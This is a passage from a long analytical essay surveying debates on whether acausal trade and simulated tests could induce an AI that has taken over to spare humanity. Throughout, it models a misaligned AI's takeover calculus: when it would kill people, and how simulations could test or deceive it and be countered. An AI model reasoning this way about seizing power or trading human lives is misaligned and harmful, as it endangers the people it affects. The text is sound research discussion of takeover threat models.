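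The probability of being in a simulation also matters to an AI that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi suggests asking much more of such an AI. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values, but give it only a 50 per cent chance if it merely spares the humans, and at most 25 per cent if it harms them unnecessarily. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of being in a simulation and would survive in base reality whatever it did. Its overall chance of survival is then 100 per cent if it hands over power, 55 per cent if it spares the humans and at most 32.5 per cent if it harms them. If it puts the chance of being in a simulation at only 10 per cent, the figures are 100, 95 and at most 92.5 per cent, and a small risk that the successor would betray it could be enough to stop it handing over power. Soares thinks an AI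 of this kind should treat the offer as a threat and ignore it.

### When a whole universe cannot buy a star

The rarer the civilisations offering the trade are, the more each must give up, and at some point they don't have enough. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, an event with even odds splits a branch into two, each with half the weight. If a doomed world would have needed 75 such events to go differently for its people to survive, the surviving branches have a weight of about 2^−75, or one part in 4 × 10^22. By the inequality, the survivors would then have to give up about 4 × 10^22 stars for one star to be spared for the humans. That is roughly the number of stars a civilisation could hope to reach, so the trade would take everything they have.

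Soares offered 2^−75 as this threshold, and later stressed that it wasn't an estimate of our own chances. More importantly, he distinguished the probability of survival from the share of branches in which humanity survives. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance need not think that it will survive in 20 per cent of the branches starting from today. Soares guessed that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", and that we don't know which way.

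You might, for example, give equal odds to two views about building safe AI, one on which it is easy and nearly every branch succeeds, and one on which it is hard and only one branch in 2^100 does. Your overall chance of success is about 50 per cent, but neither view implies that half the branches succeed. If an AI does take over, the hard view is almost certainly right. Each surviving branch would then need about 34 million universes to trade for a single star in each branch where AI took over.

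This is a serious difficulty for an AI that already knows which view is right. But if an AI hasn't yet worked that out and reasons updatelessly, a policy of sparing humans has an even chance of gaining B in nearly all branches and an even chance of losing C in nearly all branches, so the policy is worthwhile if B exceeds C. This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, except that the AI is uncertain about a fact of computer science instead of a coin flip.

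Matolcsi's rule that the AI must commit early is therefore more important than it looks. A commenter argued that even if humans never had a chance, the AI couldn't know this without gathering evidence about them. Habryka answered that superintelligences trading acausally can take as long as they like to work things out. But under Matolcsi's rules, an AI that waits loses the reward if it is in a simulation.

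Matolcsi suggested ways to make the AI trust a low estimate of humans' chances less. The simulators could create civilisations even more disorganised than ours, so that an AI surrounded by incompetent humans would suspect that more competent ones were running its world. They could also tamper with simulated AIs' reasoning to make them underestimate the humans. An AI in base reality that calculated a tiny probability then couldn't be sure that its own reasoning hadn't been tampered with. Matolcsi was unsure whether this would be ethical.

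### How rare the survivors are

Matolcsi also disputed that the surviving branches are so rare. He saw no reason to count only recent splits, since a civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago could still be similar enough to think of the same deal. Soares agreed that earlier splits help a great deal. He thought it very likely that 75 quantum events starting 50 years ago could save us, because they could change who was born. But he expected more distant relatives to care less about us in particular, and to have many other doomed populations to rescue.

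Matolcsi's other reply used Soares's own career as an example. Quantum events helped to determine that Soares was born, rather than a sibling with less talent for the work. If all the quantum events of the past 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2^−75, one person's life work could not change it by more. Someone who believed this would expect to save more lives by buying mosquito nets to prevent malaria than by doing Soares's work.

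Greenblatt put numbers on the argument by supposing that Soares is 35 and that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. If his effect on the risk were much smaller, he might have chosen different work. Since about one bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago could decide whether somebody equally useful was born, a single bit can change the risk by at least one in 10 billion. That change is about 4 × 10^12 times the threshold.

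Greenblatt supposed that around ten bits from only ten years back could give Soares an extra week of work, perhaps by changing the weather so that he avoided an illness. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the extra week lowers the risk by about one part in 10 trillion. Dividing by 1,024, to count only the branches where all ten bits come out as needed, gives about 10^−16, still more than three million times the threshold.

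Soares answered that it makes sense to work on a problem even in a deterministic universe, as long as you don't know the outcome. He accepted that the survivors have much more weight than 2^−75 in some worlds he considers plausible, and that those worlds make his work worthwhile. For worlds where Earth is utterly doomed, his best guess was that saving it, starting today, would take more than 75 quantum events, though he hadn't thought about this much.

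Greenblatt's one in 10 billion is an average over different views about how hard the problem is, and he admitted this made the argument messy. Suppose Soares's work changes the outcome in one branch in 5 billion on the easier view and in none on the harder one. The average is still one in 10 billion, but the AIs that take over are mostly in worlds where the harder view is right and survivors who would pay are extremely rare. So the argument shows that the survivors can't be below the threshold in every world that Soares takes seriously, but not that they are above it in the worlds that need rescuing. Soares has given no strong reason to think they are below it there.

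### A share in proportion to the chance of winning

Lucius Bushnaq, another AI researcher, derived a limit from an example of ordinary bargaining. Alice and Bob both want a pie, and both think Bob has only a small probability p of winning a fight for it. They may settle by giving Bob a slice, but its size will be roughly proportional to p. Bushnaq doubted that Bob could get more by promising to simulate Alice many times if he won.

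The price inequality leads to the same limit. The weaker side can't hand over more than the whole of a universe it wins. If we call that 1, the AI will give up at most q/(1 − q) of its own, which is very nearly q when q is small. With a one in 1,000 chance of winning, the weaker side can get at most about a thousandth of each universe it loses, and with a one in a billion chance, about a billionth. Soares's threshold is the case where this share shrinks to one star. Simulations can't raise the limit, and an AI that wins most of the time could run far more of them than its opponents.

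Habryka concluded that acausal trade can multiply whatever success humanity would have had anyway but can't replace it. If no one anywhere builds a safe AI, there is no one to give the other side anything in return. Trade also gives people no reason to work less hard on safety, because everything they could offer comes from the worlds where they succeed.

Even a small share of a universe is enormous, since a billionth of the stars within reach is about 40 trillion. Bushnaq saw no reason why the weaker side's share should give humanity a billion years rather than a year or an hour. Greenblatt thought that a hundred-millionth of expected resources would be enough to stop the AI from killing people. Which of them is right depends on how large C is.

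### What it costs to spare people

An AI that spares Earth may lose less from giving up the planet than from expanding into space later. An AI that didn't care about humans could turn all of Earth into factories for space probes, and leaving it habitable might slow the AI down. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Rival civilisations might also claim territory in the meantime. Since the nearest of them are probably at least 100 million light years away, Matolcsi puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. A loss of that size would be far more than ten planets, and he would increase the offer to match.

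In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. Habryka thought the AI could lose much more by sparing them, perhaps a substantial fraction of its future, because someone might build a rival AI or an asteroid might destroy it while it held back. Matolcsi answered that an AI has reason to use violence until no one can challenge it, but that hunting down everyone in Argentina would do little to secure its position.

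The table shows how the price changes with C, including a cost of 1 per cent to illustrate Habryka's worry.

| Cost of sparing humans, as a share of a universe | Payment needed if q is 1/1,000 | Rarest payers who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 999 stars | About 1 in 4 × 10^22 |
| A trillionth | About a billionth of a universe | About 1 in a trillion |
| A billionth | About a millionth of a universe | About 1 in a billion |
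| A hundred-millionth | About a hundred-thousandth of a universe | About 1 in 100 million |
| 1 per cent | About ten universes | About 1 in 100 |

The disagreement about C therefore matters as much as the one about q. Payers with a weight of one in 10 billion, the figure Greenblatt used, could easily buy a star and could cover a cost of a trillionth, but they couldn't pay for a year's delay at Matolcsi's upper limit. Matolcsi and Greenblatt both acknowledged that payers this rare would struggle.

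No reward the other side could realistically offer would make the takeover itself peaceful. If killing many people raised the AI's chance of winning by only one in a million, the AI would gain about 4 × 10^16 stars in expectation, which far outweighs losing a few planets from its reward. Matolcsi accepts this, and expects an AI that took the deal to avoid pointless killing but not to spare a country whose destruction helped it to win.

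### Whether later generations would honour the deal

The payers will already have survived by the time they can pay, and nothing they do will cause an AI in another world to spare its humans. Matolcsi worried that he might then be unwilling to pay. He is now afraid of losing everyone he loves, and a few planets seem little to give up. After a million safe years, he might decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He wanted to make a promise now so that his future self would still pay once the danger had passed.

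Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, warned that acausal trade could be dangerous and advised against strong commitments, which he considered unnecessary. He thought people should promise only to consider the argument carefully once they had a safe superintelligence, and to carry out the plan if it still seemed good.

Wei Dai doubted that such a promise was possible, because nothing we can do today would bind the people who would have to keep it. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich. The adult will just ignore the vow. Matolcsi replied that a rich man might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures.

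Dai didn't think the comparison would hold. Extra money is worth less to us the more we have, partly because we run out of good uses for it. A future utilitarian who turned resources directly into something valuable wouldn't run out of uses for them, and would regard a hundred-millionth of a universe as hundreds of trillions of stars that could have supported happy lives. He granted that we might feel we owed something to our former selves, but expected people in the far future to have settled such questions.

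If only a fraction h of the paying worlds honour the deal, the price becomes

B > C(1 − q)/(hq).

One commenter suggested that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep their word, so it would put the chance at 50 per cent and accept the trade anyway. In the example with a price of 999 planets, those who did pay would then have to offer more than 1,998. But Soares's distinction applies here too, because the AI may be uncertain about a single fact, such as whether all wise civilisations eventually become total utilitarians. If they do, h is zero everywhere, and an AI that can work this out has nothing to gain from sparing anyone.

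The deal could still go ahead even if only a few people wanted it. If everyone alive were given an equal share of the universe, 80 people out of 8 billion would together own a hundred-millionth of it, enough to cover Matolcsi's upper limit for a year's delay if the two kinds of world were equally common. If q were 1/1,000, it would take about 80,000 people giving up their whole share, or eight million giving up 1 per cent of theirs. The deal requires that such people exist and have the right to spend their shares as they wish. Matolcsi thought a future without any such people would not be a very good one.

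Greenblatt thought a promise made in advance would matter only in narrow circumstances. People who care as much about other universes as about their own will want to keep their side of the trade anyway, and so will updateless agents. The promise would mainly help people who expect to stop caring once they are safe. Dai himself no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory. He said that if his future self follows something like it, he will do so because he thinks it is right, not because he once promised to.

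After the discussion, Matolcsi made a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it, unless a new reason against it emerges.

An AI has to judge promises like this during the takeover and just after it, when it would give up the most by sparing people. Greenblatt pointed out that the AI may not yet be able to predict what people in the far future will do. Those people will know this, and if they conclude that their decision to keep the promise had no effect on what the AI did, they have no reason to keep it. A binding commitment would solve the problem, but Dai objects that we have no way to make one.

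## How many possible civilisations dilute each one's contribution

Dilution is the fall in one civilisation's contribution to another as the number of possible contributors, recipients or rival simulators grows. The payment inequality treats everyone who can pay as one group and every doomed world as another, but a real payer would face a huge number of populations it could help, rivals who simulate the same AI for their own purposes, and many apparent partners that don't exist.

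Three things can dilute a civilisation's contribution. A civilisation may split the resources it offers among many recipients, rival simulators may divide the influence over a single prediction, and civilisations may spend effort on partners who don't exist or whom they have misidentified. The shares each recipient gets can still add up to a large total, but effort spent on partners who don't exist is wasted.

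### One budget, many recipients

Soares doubted that anyone is well placed to give up resources to save a doomed population. Branches of quantum history that split off just before the AI took over contain the same people, who would care the most, but whatever doomed the one branch has almost certainly doomed the others. Branches that split off earlier survive more often, but their inhabitants have far more doomed populations to think about and less reason to favour any particular one. The most distant candidates are all evolved species, some of which might give up resources to save any other, but Soares objected that they have "rather a lot of fools to pay for".

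Matolcsi answered that counting more civilisations also adds more survivors, so the outcome depends on the ratio of saved worlds to doomed ones. To see why, suppose there are a million civilisations of equal weight, 1 per cent of them survive, and each survivor divides a millionth of its universe equally among all the others.

- Each gift is a millionth of a millionth, or 10^−12 of a universe.
- There are 10,000 survivors, so each recipient gets 10,000 gifts.
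- The total for each recipient is 10^−8 of a universe, or about 400 trillion stars.

A single gift would barely cover the lowest guess at what an AI loses by sparing its humans, which was a trillionth of a universe. The total is just enough to cover Matolcsi's upper limit for a year's delay. With a billion civilisations instead of a million, each gift would be 1,000 times smaller, but there would be 1,000 times as many survivors and the total would still be 10^−8. In general, if there are N civilisations, a share s of them survive, and each survivor spends a fraction f of its universe, then each recipient gets

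(f/N) × sN = sf.

As the number of possible civilisations (N) grows, each one contributes less to each recipient, but proportionally more of them contribute, so N cancels and the total each recipient gets stays the same. That total falls only if a smaller share of civilisations survives, if the survivors commit fewer resources, or if the number of recipients grows faster than the number of contributors.

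The same formula helps with Soares's trade-off. The figures in this table are only illustrative.

| Who pays | Share that survive | Part of a universe each spends | What each doomed population gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches that split off in the last days | 1 in 10^23 | A tenth | 10^−24, about a twenty-fifth of a star |
| Branches that split off 50 years ago | 1 in a million | A thousandth | 10^−9, about 40 trillion stars |
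| All evolved species | 1 in 100 | A millionth | 10^−8, about 400 trillion stars |

Here the strangers spend 100,000 times less of their universe than the closest relatives would, but still provide by far the most help. If strangers would spend only a trillionth, they would provide 10^−14 of a universe, and the 50-year-old branches would be the better hope. So the number of "fools" isn't a problem in itself. Wider circles provide less help only if concern for others falls faster than the survival rate rises, and nobody has data on that.

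Recipients can outnumber donors if many civilisations would accept help but never give it. Suppose only one in ten would help others if it survived. If these donors help everyone, each recipient's total falls from 10^−8 to 10^−9. If they help only those who would have done the same, a tenth as many donors support a tenth as many recipients, and the total returns to 10^−8. Soares described a pool of this kind while summarising Greenblatt's position. Surviving members search for members that died, check that these would have contributed if they had lived, and give resources to the AIs that took over in exchange for sparing them. In his example, the survivors spend a millionth of their resources, one member in a thousand survives, and the AI discounts the offer by a further factor of a thousand for distance, transaction costs and competing offers. That leaves a trillionth of a universe, or about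 40 billion stars, for each member that fails.

Soares's main doubt about the pool was that its members might all fail together. If building a safe AI is either easy enough for everyone or too hard for anyone, the pool never contains both members that can give help and members that need it. An AI would then have a reason to accept the deal only if it committed before finding out which was true.

### Helping the wrong population

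A civilisation that can't help everybody might pick one population at random. Soares imagined that one branch in a billion contains a much more competent civilisation, which he called dath ilan, and that the rest resemble Earth and die. Dath ilan could toss 30 quantum coins to pick one of the billion dead civilisations (2^30 is about a billion) and give it a millionth of dath ilan's universe. By the formula above, each dead civilisation gets 10^−15 of a universe on average, or about 40 million stars. Soares's own figure was a thousand times smaller, but he agreed that even this would be "enough to keep the lights running".

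The lottery gives each civilisation the same amount on average as equal shares do. In the model with a million civilisations, suppose every survivor puts its whole millionth into one civilisation drawn at random. A given civilisation then has about a 1 per cent chance of being drawn by a survivor, so on average it receives 1 per cent of a millionth, again 10^−8.

One commenter on Matolcsi's post used this to argue that mistakes about whom to help also cancel out. They imagined trying to resurrect a dead person by filling a computer file with quantum randomness. Any one attempt has a negligible chance of producing the right person, but if people in a vast number of branches try it, a file that is wrong for one of them is right for another, and each dead person is resurrected about once on average, in some branch. Likewise, a civilisation that builds a poor model of one AI may have built a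 good model of another. The commenter concluded that traders could ignore the branching and consider only how likely a safe AI is. If that probability is about 10 per cent, give or take a factor of ten, a civilisation would have to give roughly ten planets for every planet spared.

This is a good reply to the worry that a contributor will help the wrong civilisation, as long as every civilisation it might help by mistake is real. If most of the possible files describe people who never lived in any branch, most of the resurrections won't bring back anyone who died.

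The number of civilisations also matters less if they are weighted by a measure instead of counted equally, because a civilisation helping others can divide its resources among them in proportion to their weight. Adding a trillion civilisations that together carry a billionth of the weight would reduce the others' shares by only a billionth. Greenblatt drew the corresponding conclusion that helping places with a higher measure takes more resources.

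### Rivals for the same prediction

If N simulators run equally many copies of Matolcsi's oracle, each controls 1/N of what the oracle expects to observe. The same is true of N universes with equal weight in the universal prior. Dividing influence differs from dividing a budget because the rivals' contributions don't add up to anything they all want.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that different civilisations' influence would cancel out, because for any decision, roughly as many should want to push the forecast one way as the other. Each civilisation can predict this, conclude that its efforts would achieve very little, and not try.

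Even rivals with equal weight only partly cancel each other out. If 100 of them each choose a side at random, the typical split is about 55 to 45, which leaves the forecast 5 percentage points from even. With a million rivals, the typical deviation is 0.05 points. For N rivals, each one's share is proportional to 1/N, but the net push on the forecast is proportional to 1/√N, so it shrinks more slowly. If the rivals' values lean in one direction, adding more rivals doesn't reduce the push at all. Matolcsi's oracle assumes such a lean when it decides that most simulators would favour the aliens.

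Xu first replies that the rivals are unlikely to have equal influence. If three universes take 100, 110 and 120 bits to describe, the simplest has 99.9 per cent of their combined weight in the universal prior. Different civilisations also care about different decisions, so perhaps only one or two universes are simple enough to have much influence and contain a civilisation interested in a particular choice.

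Whether one universe dominates depends on how many rivals there are at each length. In this example, 1,024 universes of 110 bits would together match the leader. If there were a single shortest universe and the number of universes grew by half with each added bit, the shortest would have a quarter of the total weight. If the number grew by 90 per cent per bit, it would have only a twentieth. Nobody knows the rate for inhabited universes. Simulators that rely on running copies have no such exponential advantage over each other while there is still room for more copies. To have a thousand times a rival's influence, a simulator needs a thousand times as many copies.

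Xu's second reply is a method for rivals that really are equal. If 100 universes have the same influence but different preferences, each can exert its influence with a probability of 1 per cent. Each then gets a hundredth of the resources at stake in expectation, which may be well worth the effort if those resources are vast.

The arithmetic is slightly less favourable if the lotteries are independent. The chances are about 37 per cent that no universe acts (0.99^100), 37 per cent that exactly one does, and 26 per cent that two or more do. If those that clash share the prize equally, each universe expects about 0.63 per cent of it. To get the full 1 per cent, all 100 would have to use the same lottery, for example by computing a number from the details of the decision and using it to pick the winner. They would then need to agree on who belongs to the group, which is a problem coalitions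 face.

The losers must also stay silent from the beginning. If they transmit accurate data up to the decision and then continue to predict honestly, their programs keep their weight, and the winner controls only a hundredth of the influencers' share of the forecast. If they transmit nothing, their programs drop out and the winner competes only with the ordinary programs, but the influencers' combined weight falls by a factor of 100. As with the lottery in Christiano's story, a combined lead of 1,000 to 1 over ordinary physics would be large enough to keep the winner ahead. With a lead of only 10 to 1, the winner would have 9 per cent of the forecast, so the device would destroy most of the influence it was meant to share.

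### Simulations run to cancel other simulations

Rivals can also deliberately dilute each other's contributions. Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that has taken over could answer Matolcsi's plan with simulations of its own, in which young AIs pursue their goals and nobody rewards them for sparing humans. The AI wins more often, so it can do this with fewer resources.

Suppose humans win in one world in 1,000 and run a million simulations in each world they win. That makes about 1,000 simulated AIs for every real one, so an AI that counts copies is 99.9 per cent confident that humans are testing it. If the AIs that win in the other 999 worlds run 100,000 simulations each, that confidence falls to about 1 per cent.

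Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the reward, not the simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values planets linearly would lose by offering more than they do. This reply works for AIs that compare rewards, but not for an AI that simply acts on whatever situation is most likely, because Bushnaq's simulations would change its mind without offering any reward. Matolcsi proposed running large numbers of simulations partly to persuade AIs of that type, so the objection still applies to that part of his plan.

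He also wrote that his hope could fail if there are too many possible simulators with too many different goals. The AI might then become so uncertain about what they want that it does what it would have done anyway, or serves whichever simulators seem most likely. He thought it quite unlikely that many other hypotheses would be as plausible to the AI as a successful humanity. Greenblatt thought the objection probably didn't apply to an AI that weighs rewards sensibly. Such an AI only has to compare total payments with total costs, as in the payment inequality, and simulators who don't care what happens to humans don't change either total.

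Rivals who bid for something incompatible do make a difference, and a slightly higher bid can eliminate the lower bidder's influence. Soares's example is an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker turns its last one into staples. The paperclip-maker can't both leave Earth to its people and make it into staples. If human bidders offer it 1,000 planets in total and the staple-maker offers 1,001, it will make staples, and the humans' offer achieves nothing. In a forecast, by contrast, two rivals with nearly equal weight would each have about half of the influence.

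### Paying people who never existed

Soares's most technical objection was that survivors might not know who died. He compared them to someone studying a box of gas that started out compressed in one corner. After a long time, it is much easier to describe a plausible-looking arrangement of the particles than one that would return to the corner if run backwards. Similarly, a distant civilisation could imagine endless realistic-looking human histories, but very few would have appreciable weight in the actual quantum multiverse.

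He measured the difficulty by the number of bits, k, that the survivors can't resolve. For every real civilisation there are 2^k imaginary ones that the survivors can't distinguish from it, so only one part in 2^k of the resources they commit reaches anyone real. The table applies this fraction to the earlier total of 10^−8 of a universe.

| Unresolved bits | Total reaching each real civilisation | In stars |
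|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^−8 of a universe | 400 trillion |
| 10 | 10^−11 | 400 billion |
| 30 | 10^−17 | 400,000 |
| 50 | 10^−23 | Less than half a star |
| 1,000 | About 10^−309 | Effectively nothing |

Soares guessed that at least 50 bits would remain even if the survivors used whole stars to work on the problem. At 50 bits, if one related branch in a billion survived, it couldn't buy a star for each real population even with everything it owned. He found it very easy to believe that 1,000 bits would remain. The commenter's argument about wrong targets doesn't help here, because the imaginary civilisations aren't the right target for anyone.

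Information is valuable because each bit of uncertainty that a civilisation resolves doubles what reaches the real recipients. Ten bits of reliable information would help them as much as a thousandfold increase in the resources being given. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* suggests that traders could get some of this information by trading with people who run simulations. But simulated histories reduce the uncertainty only if the simulators know which histories are real, which is the problem the traders started with.

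### Why Soares withdrew the objection

Matolcsi thought this objection failed against his own plan, because the AI knows no more than the simulators. He imagined that evolved life succeeds in half of all branches and runs two simulations of a failed takeover in each of them. A young AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then notices that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes. Some of these details might be impossible in base reality, but the AI can't tell, so it has no reason to change its estimate.

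Suppose 1,000 kinds of world really occur, and the simulators, unable to identify them, choose at random from a million kinds that look plausible. An AI that knew the list of 1,000 and found its own world on it would divide the odds of being simulated by 1,000, because only one random simulation in 1,000 would match a kind on the list. An AI that knew only the million plausible kinds would learn nothing from finding itself in one of them, so its odds would stay at two to one. The unresolved bits therefore weaken the offer only to the extent that the AI can resolve them and the simulators can't.

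Soares at first rejected this. He argued that an AI looking for the simplest explanation of its observations should conclude that it lives on an ordinary branch of physics, because specifying one simulation among all those the simulators might have run takes extra bits. He and Matolcsi agreed to bet money on the question and let judges decide. Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms in private, and he commented on Matolcsi's post that his own argument had been "straightforwardly incorrect".

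He gave two reasons. First, the simulators live on a branch of high weight themselves, so what they simulate needn't be as scattered as he had assumed. They could even wait until a real species in their own territory was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that as their sample. Second, even if their guesses were widely scattered, AIs should accept the deal as long as the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs have the same range of values as real ones. No particular AI has to receive a reward meant for it. If 1 per cent of real AIs and 1 per cent of simulated ones want paperclips, then paperclip-makers as a group make 1 per cent of the concessions and receive 1 per cent of the rewards.

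A commenter still thought the argument failed for an ideal reasoner, which could distinguish a nearly perfect simulation from a real history. Soares agreed that superintelligences might be hard to fool, and that simulators who couldn't fool them would have much less to offer. This is another reason for Matolcsi's rule that the AI must commit while it is still young.

Soares also proposed a simpler arrangement, in which survivors could offer any AI they meet in space a star in exchange for stored copies of the people who made it. This avoids guesswork because the AI they meet is certainly real, and other AIs that expect such visitors have a reason to keep copies. The copies might not like what happens to them afterwards, because some buyers would have purposes of their own.

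The exponential loss therefore no longer applies to a test that many different AIs can take without anyone identifying them. It still applies when whoever provides the benefit has to describe the recipient correctly, for instance to recreate the people of a particular lost world.

### The double decrease

Even when a civilisation knows what kind of trading partner it is looking for, it may doubt that one exists. Stuart Armstrong examined this doubt in his 2017 series of posts, *Acausal trade* (distinct from the reference page of the same name). In his simplest model, each agent is alone in a room and can act only there. It can give up some of what it values to produce something that an agent in another room would value, but that room may be empty.

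Take two agents in mirror-image positions. The first small favour costs almost nothing, and favours become more expensive as they grow, so a favour of size x costs the giver x²/2 in total. Let q be the probability that the other agent exists. If both follow a policy of doing favours of size x, each expects to gain

qx − x²/2.

This is largest when x = q, and the gain is then q²/2.

| Chance that the partner exists | Size of the favour | Expected net gain |
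|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

When partners become less likely, an agent receives favours less often, and each favour is also smaller because the giver has the same doubts. Armstrong calls this the double decrease. If partners become ten times less likely, the gain falls by a factor of 100. The same happens with anything else that makes a partner less reliable, such as uncertainty about its values, a breakdown in bargaining, or designers who deliberately build agents that don't trade. If designers built one agent in ten this way, the remaining agents would lose 19 per cent of their gains.

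The result depends on each further concession taking more resources than the last. In Matolcsi's trade, the AI either spares one Earth or doesn't, so doubt about those making the offer has no effect until the offer is worth less to the AI than what it gives up by sparing Earth, at which point the trade fails.

One commenter on a different discussion, between Soares and Greenblatt, defended trading with parties that might not exist. The commenter gave humanity a 15 per cent chance of producing a safe AI and expected trading partners to discount its promises by that figure, not by anything like 2^−75. In Armstrong's model, trade would still happen with a 15 per cent chance of existing, but it would yield only about 2 per cent of the gains available to two agents who were each certain that the other existed.

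### Unusual civilisations and crowds of candidates

Unusual agents are at a particular disadvantage. Armstrong points out that causally disconnected agents know nothing about you except what they can infer about agents in general, and you can't tell them that you exist. Your existence may be evidence that your type is more common than they think, but only agents of your type have that evidence, so you may end up trading mainly with your own type.

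An unusual agent also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a human who becomes dictator by chance and makes decisions in a way that has nothing in common with other people's. Outsiders can't know about this accident, so the dictator can refuse every trade without changing how outsiders treat humanity. Humanity can't exploit this by appointing such a person on purpose, because outsiders could then predict it. If every agent is unusual enough and wants sufficiently different things, Armstrong thinks there may be no acausal trade at all. Another commenter suggested that genuine traders might be vastly outnumbered by agents who, because of a modelling error, "trade" with partners who don't exist. The commenter asked for someone to model this across a set of programs not chosen for their willingness to trade, but no such model has appeared in these discussions.

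Armstrong's reason for optimism was that there might be so many potential agents that a great deal of trade happens anyway. In his model, the gains grow in proportion to the number of partners if each new one is as likely to exist as the old ones and wants something separate. With N candidates that each exist with probability q, the expected gain is Nq²/2. But a longer list of candidates often means that each is less likely to exist. One certain partner gives an expected gain of 0.5. A hundred candidates with a 1 per cent chance each also make one partner on average, but the expected gain is only 0.005, and for 10,000 candidates with a chance of one in 10,000 each it is 0.00005. The gain shrinks because the agent has to spread its effort over so many possible preferences that hardly any of it benefits a partner who exists.

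How a civilisation values what it receives also matters. Armstrong notes that someone who wants as much of a thing as possible is indifferent between one certain supplier and a one-in-a-million chance of a million suppliers. Someone who mainly wants the thing to exist somewhere would much prefer the certain supplier, since the other 999,999 would add little.

Shared values remove most of the loss from having many possible partners. Suppose the hundred unlikely candidates all want the same thing. An agent that does a favour of size x then loses x²/2 only once, and the favour benefits whichever candidates exist. Each agent has one partner on average, so its expected gain is x − x²/2, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at x = 1. This equals the gain from one certain partner and is a hundred times the gain from doing separate favours for a hundred candidates who want different things. A civilisation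 that can't tell which of its possible partners are real can therefore avoid much of the dilution by producing what most of them would value.

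## Competition, coalitions and threats

Civilisations can all benefit from producing something most of them value, but they can't all control the same forecast. Suppose two civilisations simulate Matolcsi's oracle, one to make it recommend war and the other to make it recommend surrender. The decision takes place in a third world that neither can reach. If both double the number of copies they run, their odds relative to each other stay the same, and each has used computing power that it could have used for something it values at home.

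The rivals need some of this spending because their copies have to outnumber the original oracles, just as influencers who work through the universal prior have to outweigh ordinary physics. Any spending beyond that mostly offsets the other side's.

### A contest over one forecast

A simple model shows how much two rivals might waste. Suppose control of the forecast is worth 100 units of resources to each. Let w be a civilisation's weight, which depends on things it can't change, such as the simplicity of its physics. Let x be its effort, such as the resources it puts into running copies. The first civilisation's share of the influence is

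w₁x₁ / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Each gains 100 times its share, minus its effort. It will raise its effort until one more unit brings in only one more unit of the prize. For the first civilisation, this happens when

100 w₁w₂x₂ / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = 1.

The second's condition is the same, with x₁ in place of x₂ on the top line. Both conditions can hold only if the two efforts are equal, and each civilisation then spends

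x = 100 w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)².

| Ratio of weights | Each spends | Shares of influence (%) | Net gains when they compete | Net gains if both spend a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 47.5 and 47.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.75 | 75 and 25 | 56.3 and 6.3 | 73.1 and 23.1 |
| 1,024 to 1 (10 bits) | 0.1 | 99.9 and 0.1 | 99.8 and 0.0001 | 99.9 and 0.09 |

Two equal rivals use up half the prize's value competing for it. If both cut their effort by the same proportion, their shares don't change and both gain. A civilisation with a 10-bit lead wins almost everything with very little effort, so it would gain little from an agreement.

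The agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. If one of two equal rivals keeps to 2.5 units, the other does best by spending about 13.3, which gives it 84 per cent of the influence and a net gain of 71, while the rival that kept the agreement gains only 13. If both spend 13.3, each gains about 37. An evidential reasoner choosing between 2.5 and 13.3 would therefore show restraint only if it thought its rival at least 84 per cent likely to make the same choice. In Lewis's game, anything above 50.05 per cent was enough, but the threshold is higher here because breaking the agreement brings such a large gain.

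### What an early bargain could save

Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that influencers would make such bargains early in their history and then use only enough resources to dominate the forecast together.

The model can include the programs for ordinary physics as a third competitor with fixed effort. Suppose these programs carry as much weight as 0.01 units of effort by either of two equal rivals. Each rival still spends about 25 units if they compete, but if they cooperate, they do best by spending 0.99 units in total, which gives them 99 per cent of the forecast and a net gain of about 49 each.

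Civilisations have good reason to bargain early. Resources already spent can't be recovered, and a civilisation that doesn't yet know how much weight it has is more likely to accept equal terms than one that has discovered a 10-bit lead.

But low spending leaves the coalition vulnerable to any civilisation that stays out. In the example, an outsider of equal weight could spend 9 units and take 90 per cent of the forecast, for a net gain of 81. Members can safely spend so little only if they can predict that everyone with comparable weight will join. They must predict this without contact, and a civilisation they fail to think of won't be bound by their agreement.

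### Outnumbering the other side's copies

Bushnaq's reply to Matolcsi's plan, that an AI which usually wins could run simulations of its own, is a very unequal contest of this kind. Here a side's weight is its probability of winning, and its effort is the number of copies it runs. Let p be humanity's small chance of winning and s the number of simulations humans run when they do. For a young AI to be confident that humans aren't testing it, leaving only a small doubt d, the AIs that win need to run about

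s × p/d

simulations each. If p is one in a million and the acceptable doubt is 1 per cent, they need only one simulation for every 10,000 that humans run. The copies can also be short and crude, since they only have to fool a young AI.

Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the reward, not the simulations. An AI that values planets linearly also has little reason to run such simulations. If humans offer enough to make sparing them worthwhile, the AI would lose a beneficial trade by persuading its younger self to refuse.

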